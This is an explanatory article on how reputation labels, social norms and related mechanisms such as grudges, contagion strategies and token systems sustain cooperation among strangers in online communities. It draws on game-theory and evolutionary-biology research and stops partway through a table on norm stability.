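# How reputation and social norms sustain cooperation among strangers in online communities

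## Why strangers fail to help one another, and how reputation can change that

Indirect reciprocity means helping people because of how they have treated others. People help members known for generosity, even when they owe them nothing, and turn away those known for refusing to help. Biologists and economists study indirect reciprocity because it could explain why people cooperate in groups too large for everyone to know one another. Designers of online communities are interested in using it because a website can record who helped whom, while people in a village have to rely on gossip.

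The typical online case is a community that depends on unpaid favours between people who will probably never meet again. On question-and-answer sites such as Quora, or Yahoo! Answers before it closed, someone spends part of an evening solving a stranger's problem. In a file-sharing network, members use their own bandwidth to let strangers copy files from their computers. Members of a hospitality exchange put up travellers for free, which takes time and brings extra laundry and some worry. The person who receives the favour rarely returns it. For example, a host in Osaka who takes in a guest from Lyon may never go to Lyon.

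Service exchange platforms are hard to run because they have many members who are anonymous to one another, according to Xiao and van der Schaar in *Socially-Optimal Design of Service Exchange Platforms with Imperfect Monitoring*. Each member deals with a randomly chosen partner without knowing who it is, though the platform does know, which turns out to be important. Payment doesn't solve the problem. Wolitzky (2022) points out in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that buyers and sellers on eBay and Airbnb can live thousands of miles apart and often deal with each other only once, and the law steps in only when the cheating is egregious.

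### The donation game

Game theorists model a single favour as the donation game. A requester asks for a service, and the provider alone decides whether to serve or refuse. Serving costs the provider c and gives the requester a larger benefit, b. If the provider refuses, neither gains or loses anything. Zhang, Park and van der Schaar (2011), in *Social Norms for Online Communities*, call this the gift-giving game. They prefer it to the prisoner's dilemma because in a prisoner's dilemma both partners want something from each other, whereas a person who can answer a question about tax law seldom needs what the asker knows.

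The model places the game in a very large population with uniform random matching. In every period, each member sends one request to a randomly drawn member and receives one, and the draws are independent from one period to the next. This is simpler than any real site, where a few enthusiasts answer most of the questions, but it captures the difficulty that the person who handles your request is almost never the person whose request you handled.

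Suppose the benefit is 10 and the cost is 1. Each member is both a provider and a recipient in a period, so a member's total payoff depends on their own choice as provider and on what everyone else does.

| | All others serve | All others refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The member serves | 10 − 1 = 9 | −1 |
| The member refuses | 10 | 0 |

In either column, refusing comes out ahead by exactly 1, the cost saved. Refusing is therefore the dominant choice, meaning the best one whatever the others do. Even without malice or confusion, members who all work this out will refuse and end up with 0, although each could have had 9.

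Many people are kinder than the players in this game, who care only about their own payoffs. The game is deliberately set up this way because a norm that holds among such players doesn't depend on anyone's good nature.

### Free riding on Gnutella

The best-known measurements of this behaviour come from Gnutella, a file-sharing network that appeared in 2000. It had no central server. Each user's program both requested and supplied files, and nobody kept a record of who gave and who took. Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free riding on Gnutella*, sampled the network's messages for 24 hours and found that almost 70 percent of users shared no files, while the top 1 percent of sharing hosts returned nearly half of all responses. They counted 22,084 of 33,335 hosts sharing nothing, or 66 percent; the higher figure allows for hosts whose network set-up blocked some transfers. About 63 percent of the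 hosts that did share files never answered a query in the sample.

Later estimates of free riding on Gnutella differ widely. Hughes, Coulson and Walkerdine (2005), in *Free riding on Gnutella revisited*, described a worsening social dilemma, in which each user does better personally by only downloading than by contributing to the common stock. Their one-week trace from 2004 put free riders at 85 percent, according to *Monitoring Challenges and Approaches for P2P File-Sharing Systems*, a survey by Hughes, Walkerdine and Lee. They mention fear of copyright prosecution as a possible reason for the rise. Zhao, Stutzbach and Rejaie (2005), in *Characterizing Files in the Modern Gnutella Network*, took snapshots of the whole network in June 2005 and found that only about 15 percent of users were free riders.

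A fall from 85 to 15 percent in a year is hard to believe, and differences in method probably account for much of it. The 2004 trace relied on messages passing through a modified Gnutella program. Zhao and colleagues asked each computer directly for its list of shared files, but on the day they analysed most closely they could reach only 410,512 of some 2.2 million computers. Many of the rest were behind firewalls or had already left the network. If every computer they missed had shared nothing, the true figure would have been about 84 percent. The two studies therefore don't strictly contradict each other, and the true figure for 2005 is unknown.

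Gnutella is also an imperfect example of the donation game. Its users chose once which folders to share, sometimes by keeping the default setting, rather than deciding on each request. Adar and Huberman therefore treated the shared files as a public good, something everyone can use whether or not they contributed. The 2000 figures still show that a great many people take without giving when doing so has no consequences. About a third of users shared files anyway, though pure self-interest would lead no one to do so.

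### Why personal grudges are not enough

Any remedy that works through self-interest must make members who refuse to help today worse off later, so its success depends on how much members care about the future. The discount factor β is how much a payoff next period is worth to a member relative to the same payoff now; at β = 0.8, a benefit of 10 next period is worth 8 today. The turnover rate α is the share of members who leave each period and are replaced by newcomers. Because a member may leave before the next period, the weight on next period's payoff is β(1 − α).

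Zhang and colleagues draw their figures for one illustrative community with b = 10, β = 0.8 and α = 0.1, and they let the cost c vary. The average member stays ten periods, and the weight on the next period is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. They set the report error ε, the probability that a service is recorded as a refusal or a refusal as a service, to 0.2. They did not measure any of these values. One wrong report in five looks pessimistic for a site where the requester only has to say whether help arrived, and a discount factor of 0.8 could be mild or drastic depending on whether a period lasts a year or a day.

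The obvious remedy is direct reciprocity, in which I help you if you helped me. It works well between two people who keep meeting. As a rule of thumb, the chance that they will meet again has to exceed c/b, which is one in ten when c = 1 and b = 10.

Among strangers the chance is far lower. Suppose Ben refuses Ana in a community of N members. Ana can retaliate only by refusing Ben when the matching sends his request to her, which happens with probability 1/(N − 1) in each period. Each refusal deprives Ben of a benefit of 10, and weighting the next period by 0.72, the one after by 0.72² and so on gives a total weight of 0.72/0.28, or about 2.57. Even if Ana never leaves and never forgets, Ben's expected loss is therefore only about 25.7/(N − 1), against the 1 he saved by refusing. That is just enough to deter him in a community of 26 members, but not in one of 27. With 10,000 members, his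 expected loss is about a quarter of one percent of what he saved.

Greater patience raises the limit but does not remove it, because the population can always grow faster than patience does. Wolitzky argues that in large societies the discount factor can be high without being high "in comparison to the population size", whereas many classic results in the theory concern players so patient that the discount factor approaches 1.

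### How reputation replaces the grudge

Wolitzky sees essentially two ways to support cooperation once a population is effectively infinite. Pairs or small groups can deal with each other repeatedly, as employers and employees do. Otherwise, as in indirect reciprocity, people need some central source of information about their current partner, such as an online rating.

Now suppose every member of the same community has a reputation label, good or bad, that any provider can see. When Ben refuses Ana, his label turns bad. Next period he makes a request of his own to someone who has never heard of Ana, and that person sees the label and refuses. Ben has saved 1 now but lost a benefit of 10 next period, which is worth 7.2 to him today. Report errors reduce the 7.2, because some refusals are recorded as services and some helpful providers lose their good label by mistake, but at these values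 the remaining loss is still greater than the 1 he saved.

The calculation no longer depends on N, because whoever Ben meets will punish him, even if he never meets Ana again. The threat is therefore as strong among ten million members as among thirty. But somebody has to keep the labels and make sure they are reasonably accurate. Because the platform knows who everyone is, it can attach the labels to the right accounts while members remain strangers to each other.

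Researchers use "indirect reciprocity" for two kinds of behavior. In the downstream form, I help you because you helped others, while in the upstream form, usually called paying it forward, I help you because others helped me. Under the downstream form, a member who refuses to help bears the consequences. Under the upstream form, if Ben refuses Ana, she may be less inclined to help the next person who needs it, but in a large community that person is hardly ever Ben. Paying it forward may well spread goodwill among people who already have some, but it gives a free rider no reason to stop. Reputation systems, ratings and other online trust mechanisms all rely on the downstream form.

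### What a social norm consists of

A label has no effect until members agree on how to respond to it and how people earn it. A social norm, in the technical sense, consists of two rules that settle these questions. The action rule specifies whom to serve and whom to refuse, for example, "Serve members with a good label and refuse members with a bad one." The assessment rule specifies how serving or refusing changes the provider's label, for example, "A provider who did what the action rule requires gets a good label, and any other provider gets a bad one."

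Under such a norm, a period in the model of Zhang and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Members make their requests, and the matching sends each one to a provider.
2. Each provider sees the requester's label and serves or refuses.
3. Each requester reports what the provider did, with a chance ε that the report goes in wrong.
4. The platform updates the providers' labels according to the assessment rule.
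5. A share α of members leaves, and the same number of newcomers arrives. In the basic version they start with the best label.

The action rule and the assessment rule have to be compatible. The action rule requires providers to refuse requesters with a bad label. If providers lost their good label for every refusal, they would suffer for following the action rule and might reasonably stop. An assessment rule can avoid this by allowing justified refusals, but only if the assessor knows the requester's label as well as the provider's action.

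Terminology varies a good deal between sources. Xiao and van der Schaar call the combination of a rating update rule and a recommended strategy a "rating mechanism". They note that others call the rating "reputation", and that one founding paper uses "social norm" for the recommended strategy alone, which is only half of what Zhang and colleagues mean by the term.

A norm can last among self-interested people only if it is an equilibrium. Economists usually mean a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing their own behaviour while everyone else's stays the same. Zhang and colleagues similarly call a norm sustainable if no member can gain by breaking it while all the others keep it, whatever the requester's label. In a strict equilibrium, breaking the norm must leave a member worse off, not just no better off.

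A norm can be an equilibrium and still be bad for the community. "Always refuse, whatever the label" is sustainable because a member who starts serving when nobody else does spends effort and gets nothing back. Zhang and colleagues use this norm to prove that their design problem always has at least one solution, though a dismal one. Reputation makes cooperation among strangers possible, but the same community with the same software can still settle into helping no one.

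### Where the idea came from

Two groups of researchers developed these ideas more or less separately. Wolitzky traces the work on indirect reciprocity in biology to Richard Alexander's 1987 writing and a 1998 paper by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. Nowak and Sigmund studied image scoring, in which a member's public score rises with each act of help and falls with each refusal. They found that cooperation requires the chance of knowing someone's reputation to exceed c/b, the cost of helping divided by its benefit. With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 1, members must know the reputation of more than one requester in ten.

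Biologists in this tradition model how more successful strategies spread, and look for a norm that is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small group behaving differently earns less than everyone else. Wolitzky cautions that they tend to compare only a few strategies chosen in advance, such as always cooperating or always defecting. A norm that beats those may still lose to a strategy they didn't consider.

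Economists started from repeated games. Their folk theorem holds, roughly, that sufficiently patient players who keep meeting can sustain any outcome that benefits them all. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, extended it to people who keep changing partners, where others punish anyone who cheats one person. His first main result was an example of a community that sustains cooperation although its members know only their own experience. His second was that a community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome if its members carry a label "such as reputation, membership, or licence" that is updated systematically.

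Wolitzky is sceptical that the first result, which seems to make labels unnecessary, is a good guide to real communities. He argues that once a model allows for a little incomplete information, such as a few players who don't behave rationally, community enforcement needs sanctions aimed at particular people, and those require a lot of information and communication. The second result has held up better as a basis for online systems. Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite extended the idea of labels to more general games in 1995.

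Neither paper was much help to someone running a website. Both focused on what becomes achievable as the discount factor approaches 1, and economists of the time mostly assumed that everyone's conduct was observed correctly. But errors matter a great deal in practice. Xiao and van der Schaar point out that if defectors keep the lowest rating permanently and mistakes occasionally happen, everyone in a fixed population will eventually have that rating.

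Zhang and colleagues reversed the question in 2011. They treated β, α and ε as conditions the community's operator cannot change, allowed for whitewashing (leaving and rejoining under a new identity to escape a bad label), and asked which sustainable norm gives members the highest average payoff. The number of norms to search grows quickly with the number of labels. Even with the assessment rule fixed, two labels allow 16 action rules and three allow 512. They also proved that if reports contain any errors, no sustainable norm in their framework reaches the full b − c per member. If everyone were served regardless of label, a bad label would carry no penalty and nobody would have a reason to serve, so some requests must go unanswered, including those of members who did everything right.

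## Deciding whether the community needs a record of past conduct

A system of labels needs someone to collect reports, store them and deal with complaints, and a norm based on labels always leaves some requests unanswered. Before building such a system, a designer should check whether a simpler arrangement would keep members helping one another.

### When personal grudges are enough

The rule of thumb for direct reciprocity, that the chance of meeting again must exceed c/b, comes from a short calculation. Suppose Ana and Ben do each other a favour every time they meet, and after each meeting there is a probability p that they will meet again. If Ben refuses today, he saves c. He also loses b − c at every later meeting, because Ana stops helping him and he stops helping her. The expected number of later meetings is p/(1 − p), so helping pays when

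c < (b − c) × p/(1 − p), which simplifies to p > c/b.

How large p is depends mostly on the size of the community. Take the earlier illustrative values, with a benefit of 10, a cost of 1 and a weight of 0.72 on next period's payoff, and treat that weight as the chance that the relationship survives another period. If the matching pairs members at random, Ana and Ben have about a 22 percent chance of meeting again in a community of 10, well above the required one in ten. In a community of 1,000 the chance is about 0.26 percent, and grudges would restrain Ben only if a favour were worth some 390 times what it cost. The limit is 24 members. (The earlier figure of 26 was slightly generous, because it ignored the effort Ben saves by no longer helping Ana.)

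Below that limit, few methods sustain cooperation better than grudges. Members only have to recognise one another and remember who let them down. A few people who never help anyone do little damage, because other members stop helping them but keep helping one another.

A large community can sometimes work like a small one by letting pairs stay together, as language-exchange partners do. But a member could exploit one partner, leave and find another. Wolitzky describes the standard remedy, in which new partners hold back at first. If they withhold help for one period, a member who cheats saves 1 now but forgoes a gain of 9 in the next period, while on probation with a new partner. This works when two people keep wanting things from each other, but not when someone has a single question about Portuguese inheritance law.

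### Letting one refusal spread

In theory, strangers who cannot recognise one another can still cooperate by using what game theorists call a contagion strategy, in which every member helps until someone refuses them and from then on refuses everybody. Kandori (1992) analysed this strategy, as did Ellison (1994) in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*.

Consider eight members whom the matching pairs at random each period, with each member of a pair deciding whether to help the other.

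1. In the first period Ben refuses Ana. Two members are now refusing.
2. In the second period Ben and Ana each refuse whoever they meet. With probability 6/7 they meet two other people, and four members are now refusing. Otherwise they meet each other and nothing changes.
3. In the third period the four refusers usually reach two more members (probability 24/35) and sometimes all four (8/35).
4. Within a period or two after that, nobody helps anybody.

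Camera and Gioffré (2014) point out in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* that the number of refusers can at most double each period. By their method, the collapse here takes just over four periods on average. Ben can foresee this. If he refuses now and keeps refusing, he can expect a total of about 20.7, compared with 32.1 from getting 9 per period for as long as he stays. So he helps, even though the community keeps no records and he doesn't know who anyone is.

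Contagion can also sustain cooperation in larger communities than grudges can, because it grows exponentially. A rough calculation at the same values gives a limit of a little over 200 members instead of 24. If the weight on the next period rises from 0.72 to 0.9, the limit rises to about five million. Wolitzky calls the requirement on patience quite permissive because it tightens only with the logarithm of the population.

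### Why the victims must want to punish

Ana does better to keep helping for a while after Ben refuses her, whereas that calculation depends on her refusing others. She knows that a collapse has begun and that so far it probably involves only Ben and herself. If she refuses the next person she meets, she saves 1 but creates another refuser, who will create more. In the eight-member community, she loses about 1.9 in future help as a result. If Ben expects her to keep helping, much of the threat against him disappears.

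Kandori solved the problem by assuming that people lose a great deal when they help someone who refuses to help them. Camera and Gioffré show that a loss of (N − 2) times the gain from mutual help is always enough, where N is the size of the community. In a community of eight where that gain is 9 and doing a favour means giving up 1, the loss would be 54. Pei (2023) notes in *Lecture 16* that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

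Ellison's solution was to soften the punishment. In each period, a random draw that everyone can see determines whether the community declares an amnesty, after which all members go back to helping. The amnesty reduces the later loss from refusing for both Ben and Ana, but not necessarily below the 1 that each would save by refusing. The table shows the expected later loss from a refusal in the eight-member community.

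| | Ben, who would refuse first | Ana, whom Ben has just refused |
|---|---|---|
| No amnesty | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Amnesty with probability 4/9 each period | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Contagion works only if Ben's figure is above 1, so that he helps, and Ana's is below 1, so that she punishes. Only the second row meets both conditions. The more refusers there already are, the less difference one more makes, so a penalty just large enough to stop Ben from refusing is too small to stop Ana. Ellison proved that an amnesty rate meeting both conditions always exists if members are patient enough.

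This scheme is ingenious, but it is hard to imagine a website using it, and Wolitzky calls the realism of such strategies debatable. All members must hear of the amnesty at the same moment, and a site that can announce it to everyone could probably also store a label for each member.

Mistakes are also a problem, because without amnesties one accidental refusal eventually ends all cooperation. Ellison showed that his version survives a little noise and remains nearly efficient, but Wolitzky points out that this result holds the population fixed while errors become rare. In a community of 10,000 with one accidental refusal per thousand favours, ten new collapses begin every period.

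Laboratory evidence gives little reason to think people permanently refuse to cooperate after a single defection. In *Cooperative strategies in anonymous economies*, Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2012) had participants play a series of prisoner's dilemmas with anonymous opponents. That strategy described individual play poorly, and participants did not get better at coordinating on cooperation with experience. But systematic defectors did not drive out systematic cooperators, so real groups may be less fragile than the theory implies, though the threat of permanent refusal may also do less to deter defection.

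### Members who never help

The most serious objection to contagion is that some people will refuse to help no matter what anyone else does. One such member is enough to start the collapse, and to restart it after every amnesty. Pei explains why this is worse than random error. After an accident and an amnesty, members can expect everyone to help again. But someone who has met many refusals may conclude that the community is full of people who never help, and then has no reason to resume helping.

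Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, proved that no strategy can sustain much cooperation in a large anonymous community where a few members never help, however patient the others are. Suppose that each of 10,000 members has a 1 percent chance of being someone who never helps. There will be about 100 such people, give or take 10. If Ben, an ordinary member, behaves exactly like one of them, the community looks as it would with 101 of them instead of 100. That is almost as likely, so the others have practically nothing to react to. Ben loses almost nothing by refusing to help, and he avoids the effort of every favour. If the ordinary strategy involved much helping, he would do better to stop. In any equilibrium, therefore, ordinary members hardly ever help.

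Letting members recognise their partners sustains cooperation only where the same pairs meet often, and personal grudges already work there. In a large community of N people, each member sees one act per period, so keeping track of everyone takes on the order of N periods. By the time Ana has learnt enough about everyone, the consequences for Ben are too distant to matter to him.

Collective punishment works no better. Suppose a site shuts for a week whenever the number of recorded favours falls below a target. If the site has 10,000 members and one report in five is wrong, the count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 40, so Ben's single favour decides whether the site meets its target at most about 1 percent of the time. Each member has that much influence only if the operator sets the target near the expected count, and the site would then shut about half the time even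 if everyone helped.

Wolitzky uses these results to argue for sanctions aimed at particular people. Such sanctions require more information as the population grows. Showing members what their next partner did last period can help, but showing them what a fixed number of randomly chosen others did does not.

Gossip is one source of such information. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) found in *Communication and Community Enforcement* that cooperation becomes possible again if partners can talk before they decide, even though nothing forces them to tell the truth. In the version Wolitzky describes, each member gives their partner an opinion of everybody else. In a community of 10,000, each member would have to give 9,998 opinions per conversation, which only a database could do.

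Alternatively, a community can split into groups small enough for grudges to sustain cooperation, but it then loses some gains from trade. With the illustrative values, each group could have at most 24 members. If a question-and-answer site were divided that way, many questions would go unanswered because no one in the asker's group could answer them.

A community with moderators also needs information about past conduct, because a moderator can suspend Ben only after finding out what he did. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky modelled specialised enforcers like these, who punish an offender once while everyone else carries on as before. The enforcers do their job because cooperation would collapse if they didn't. This makes accidental collapse much less likely, since an ordinary member and an enforcer would both have to slip.

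### Paying with tokens

Payment is the main alternative to reputation. If Ana pays Ben for his help, he has a reason to give it even if they never meet again and nobody else hears about it. The payment could be money or what economists call scrip, tokens that members can spend only inside the community.

Tokens can help strangers cooperate. In *Cooperation among strangers with and without a monetary system*, Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2020) gave laboratory participants intrinsically worthless tokens that they could offer in exchange for help. Participants began using the tokens as money on their own, and cooperation increased.

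A token balance is also a compressed record of past conduct, because it shows roughly how much help a member has given, minus the help they have received. Wolitzky lists money alongside ratings and credit reports among the institutions that give large groups enough information to cooperate. One advantage of tokens over labels is that nobody has to judge whether Ben was justified in turning away someone who has no token.

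The accounting is more demanding, though. The operator needs a balance for every account and a way to transfer a token exactly when the service takes place. Someone has to decide what happens when Ana pays and Ben's answer is useless. New accounts need tokens before they can ask for anything, which encourages people to open several and pool the starting balances. Using real money adds transaction fees, taxes and refunds, even for favours that may be worth a few cents. Some operators also don't want members to think of an evening's hospitality as a sale.

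A token system can also stop working if there are too few or too many tokens. With too few, members who have run out cannot ask for help, and members with one left save it for an emergency. With too many, nobody wants to earn more. For example, suppose members will work only until they hold five tokens, and the operator has issued five per member. Once everyone holds five, no one volunteers, even though every member has requests and could pay for them.

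Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2007), in *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, found that adding tokens makes members better off up to a point, beyond which the system suffers a "monetary crash" and no one is willing to provide a service. The best supply is therefore just below the crash point, and the operator has to find it without knowing exactly how members value their tokens. Hoarders make this harder by taking tokens out of circulation, and members who help for free can make it harder too. A few of them may make everyone better off, but too many can cause a crash because other members no longer need tokens to get help, which is a problem for communities that started out on goodwill.

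### Small favours and large ones

Even where members can see one another's records, the size of the favour matters for cooperation. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) compares a large community with pairs who stay together, in a setting where joint efforts can fail by accident. An effort succeeds with probability p if both partners do their part and always fails if either shirks. Community members can see how often a new partner's past dealings succeeded or failed, but not whose fault the failures were.

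Members start in good standing. Each failure has some probability of costing them that standing permanently, so the community tolerates some failures. When a member in good standing meets one in bad standing, neither makes an effort, and the dealing fails. The innocent member then risks losing their own standing, so contagion returns in a weaker form.

The table applies their formulas to a benefit of 10 and joint efforts that succeed nine times in ten. It gives the best average payoff as a share of what members would earn if everyone always did their part. The last column is for a community where members can decline to deal with someone without this being recorded as a failure.

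| Cost of helping | Lasting pairs | Community | Community where declining is not a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| 3 | 95% | 81% | 91% |
| 4 | 93% | 0% | 86% |

When the cost of a favour is low, the community does almost as well as lasting pairs, so even a small advantage, such as access to a wider range of expertise, makes it the better arrangement. As the cost rises, the community quickly falls behind, and at a cost of 4 it cannot sustain any cooperation. More frequent accidents also hurt the community more than the pairs.

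Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that community enforcement has a comparative advantage in low-stakes dealings such as advice and job recommendations. They assume that the temptation to cheat grows faster than the value of cooperating as stakes rise. They call this assumption standard, but say they know of no direct evidence for it. They also assume that two partners never settle for shirking when both would do better by making an effort. Without that restriction, a community can do as well as lasting pairs at some parameter values.

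The last column matters most to a designer. Much of the damage comes from a record that treats turning away a bad partner the same as letting down a good one, and a designer can change that.

### When a record is worth the trouble

A reputation norm is a good choice when the community is too large for personal grudges to deter bad behaviour and cannot split without losing the variety that attracted its members. Favours should take little effort relative to their benefit, as they usually do on a question-and-answer site. People who request help must be able to tell whether they received it, since the record depends on their reports. Accounts must also last long enough for a bad label to affect how others treat its owner.

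Labels also work only if members will want something from the community in future. A bad label punishes people only when others turn down their requests, so it can't deter a member who never makes any. This matters less for free riders, who by definition want something. But an expert who answers questions and never asks any is acting from some other motive, and the norm should avoid discouraging them.

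A hospitality exchange needs a record of past conduct more than most communities do. A host in Osaka and a guest from Lyon will probably never meet again, so holding a grudge is no use. Splitting the network into small groups would defeat its purpose, and letting a stranger sleep in one's home is risky. A simple count of each member's failures to help would work badly, because hosts must be able to turn away a guest with a bad history without damaging their own records.

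## Choosing how helping and refusing are judged

A designer who keeps records must also decide what counts as good conduct. The rule for when to help (the action rule) is usually easier to choose than the rule for judging what people did (the assessment rule), because a refusal can be either selfishness or the punishment that keeps everyone else helping.

### Image scoring

The simplest assessment rule ignores the requester. A provider who serves gets a good label, and a provider who refuses gets a bad one. This is the two-label version of the image scoring described earlier, from Nowak and Sigmund (1998), *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*.

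They simulated a population of 100 players. Each player starts with a score of 0. Helping raises the score by one point, and refusing lowers it by one. Each player helps only requesters whose score meets the player's own threshold. A player with a threshold of −5 helps everyone, and one with a threshold of +6 helps no one. Each generation brings 125 requests, so the average player has two or three encounters, too few for personal grudges to matter. Players then leave offspring in proportion to their earnings, and the offspring inherit their parent's threshold.

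When help was worth 1 to the recipient and took 0.1 from the helper, players started with a random mix of thresholds for how good a recipient's record had to be. After 166 generations, they all had a threshold of 0, which meant they helped anyone who had helped at least as often as they had refused.

Cooperation was less stable when one offspring in a thousand got a random threshold instead of its parent's, and the population cycled between strategies. Discriminating players displaced those who never helped. Players who helped everyone then spread by chance, since they earn as much as discriminators when nearly all scores are good. Once there were enough of them, players who never helped could exploit them, and the cycle began again.

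### What it costs to refuse Ben

A three-person example shows why discriminators are so vulnerable. Ben, who has a bad label, asks Ana, who has a good one, for help. Next period Ana will ask Carla, who follows the action rule. As before, a benefit of 10 next period is worth 7.2 to Ana today, and helping lowers her payoff by 1.

| | Cost to Ana now | Ana's new label | What Carla does | Ana's total |
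|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana serves Ben | 1 | Good | Serves her | 6.2 |
| Ana refuses Ben | 0 | Bad | Refuses her | 0 |

Ana does much better by serving Ben, although under the action rule she should refuse him. The table would be the same if Ben had a good label, since nothing in it depends on what he did. So if Ana gains by serving a good requester, she also gains by serving a bad one. But if everyone reasons like Ana, a bad label has no consequences, and she no longer has any reason to serve either kind of requester.

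A member would be willing to serve good requesters and refuse bad ones only if she were indifferent between serving and refusing. An operator can arrange this with Generous Scoring, which lets a refuser keep the good label some of the time. If a good label is worth 10 and serving costs 1, the operator lets refusers keep it 90 percent of the time. Members then do equally well whether or not they follow the norm, so nothing stops other habits from spreading.

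The outcome is no better if members follow the action rule out of duty. Ana refuses Ben and gets a bad label, so Carla refuses Ana and gets one too. Ben can clear his name by serving somebody, but by then Ana has a bad label. Each bad label produces another in the next period, so accidents keep adding to the total. If one intended service in a hundred fails by accident and nobody joins or leaves, half the members have a bad label after 69 periods, and in the long run all of them do.

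In the 1998 simulation, a population of discriminators rarely faced this problem because its players made no mistakes and seldom had anyone to punish. Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd added errors in *A tale of two defectors* (2003) and concluded that image scoring then cannot support indirect reciprocity. Berger and Grüne also describe analytical work in which even small errors destabilise any cooperative regime under two-label scoring (*On the stability of cooperation under indirect reciprocity with first-order information*, 2016).

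### Standing and justified refusal

The remedy is to allow justified refusals. The idea goes back to Robert Sugden, who proposed a rule based on "standing" in 1986. Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein argued in 2001 that it would outperform image scoring. A member in good standing loses it only by refusing someone else in good standing, and a member in bad standing recovers it by helping. Ana can therefore refuse Ben, save 1, and keep her good label, so Carla helps her next period.

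This also stops bad labels from spreading. Ben's bad label disappears as soon as he serves somebody, and Ana never gets one. With the same accident rate of one in a hundred, about 1 percent of members have a bad label at any time.

Panchanathan and Boyd found that standing is evolutionarily stable even with errors. Its drawback, as *A tale of two defectors* makes clear, is that it requires information about intent, specifically whether a refusal was meant as punishment, while image scoring requires only a record of what people did. In most later models, the requester's label supplies the information about intent.

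### The leading eight

Standing is one of several rules that excuse justified refusals. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for all of them in 2004. They considered every norm with two labels in which the provider's action can depend on both members' labels, and the provider's new label can depend on both labels and the action. That gives 16 action rules and 256 assessment rules, or 4,096 norms. They kept a norm only if it is evolutionarily stable and nearly everyone cooperates when errors are rare. Only eight norms met both conditions whenever b is greater than c, and these are now called the leading eight.

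All eight share the following core.

| Provider's label | Requester's label | What the provider should do | Label for doing so | Label for doing the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Serve | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuse | Good | Varies |
| Bad | Good | Serve | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Varies | Varies | Varies |

Researchers usually summarise the core as four principles:

- Maintenance of cooperation: good members serve good members and stay good.
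- Identification of defectors: anyone who refuses a good member becomes bad.
- Justified punishment: a good member may refuse a bad one and stay good.
- Apology and forgiveness: a bad member who serves a good one becomes good again.

The norms differ in only three judgments, each with two possible outcomes, which makes eight norms. These judgments also determine whether a bad provider should help a bad requester.

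| Norm | Good provider serves a bad requester | Bad provider serves a bad requester | Bad provider refuses a bad requester | What a bad provider should do with a bad requester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | Good | Good | Bad | Serve |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad | Serve |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good | Refuse |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | Refuse |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | Refuse |
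| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good | Refuse |
| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad | Refuse |
| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | Refuse |

The norms can differ this much and still succeed equally because the situations where they differ are rare. If 1 percent of members have a bad label, a bad provider meets a bad requester in one exchange in 10,000. A good provider serves a bad requester only by breaking the action rule. Murase, Kim and Baek (2021), in *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations*, point out that every rule the norms share is necessary. Without justified punishment, for instance, the norm is essentially image scoring again.

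### Simple standing and stern judging

Simple standing and stern judging are the easiest of the eight to run because they don't depend on the provider's own label. They give the same judgment in three of the four cases.

| What the provider does | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| Serves a good requester | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good requester | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses a bad requester | Good | Good |
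| Serves a bad requester | Good | Bad |

Simple standing and stern judging differ on whether helping someone with a bad label should damage the helper's own label. Suppose a host takes in a traveller with a bad label because she feels sorry for him. Under simple standing, she has wasted some effort but keeps her good label. Under stern judging, she loses it, and other hosts will turn her away until she has made up for it. Stern judging is deliberately harsh because a host who takes in everyone weakens the threat that makes other people behave.

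With the earlier values (a benefit of 10, a cost of 1 and one report in five wrong) and newcomers left out, a member who helps everybody under stern judging earns about 1.4 less per period than one who follows the norm. Under simple standing, the same member earns only about 0.17 less. Simple standing therefore does little to stop the spread of indiscriminate helpers, which caused cooperation to collapse in the image-scoring simulations.

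But simple standing treats honest members a little better when reports are unreliable. Under stern judging, a provider who justifiably refuses to help loses their good label if the refusal is mistakenly recorded as help, and 20 percent of members have a bad label at any time. Under simple standing, the provider keeps the good label, and about 17 percent of members have a bad one.

Much of the literature favours stern judging. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) modelled competition between norms, with selection both within and between groups, and stern judging won. They attribute its success to its lack of ambiguity and its combination of "implacable punishment" with prompt forgiveness. I would hesitate to apply this result to a volunteer community, though.

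A host who loses her good label because of an act of kindness may leave the site, an option these models do not include.

### One inequality for any norm

A designer can now test directly whether any norm is evolutionarily stable, rather than searching through lists of norms. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition that holds for mistakes of any frequency and for rules that assign labels partly by chance. It is the current statement of the theory for communities that use two labels and agree on who has which.

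For each combination of the provider's and requester's labels, the test compares c, the cost of serving, with the reputational gain from serving. This gain is the increase in the provider's chance of a good label from serving rather than refusing, multiplied by the long-run value of having a good label instead of a bad one. The gain must be greater than c if the action rule tells the provider to serve, and smaller than c if it tells the provider to refuse. A norm is evolutionarily stable exactly when this holds for all four combinations.

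The value of a good label is especially simple for norms that ignore the provider's own label. It equals b, because the label lasts until the member next acts as a provider, and members receive one request's worth of help on average in the meantime. (The model does not discount the future, so the value is the full 10 here and not 7.2.) Without errors, the test gives these results for a benefit of 10 and a cost of 1:

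| Norm | Reputational gain from serving a good requester (must be above 1) | Reputational gain from serving a bad requester (must be below 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 10 | 10 |
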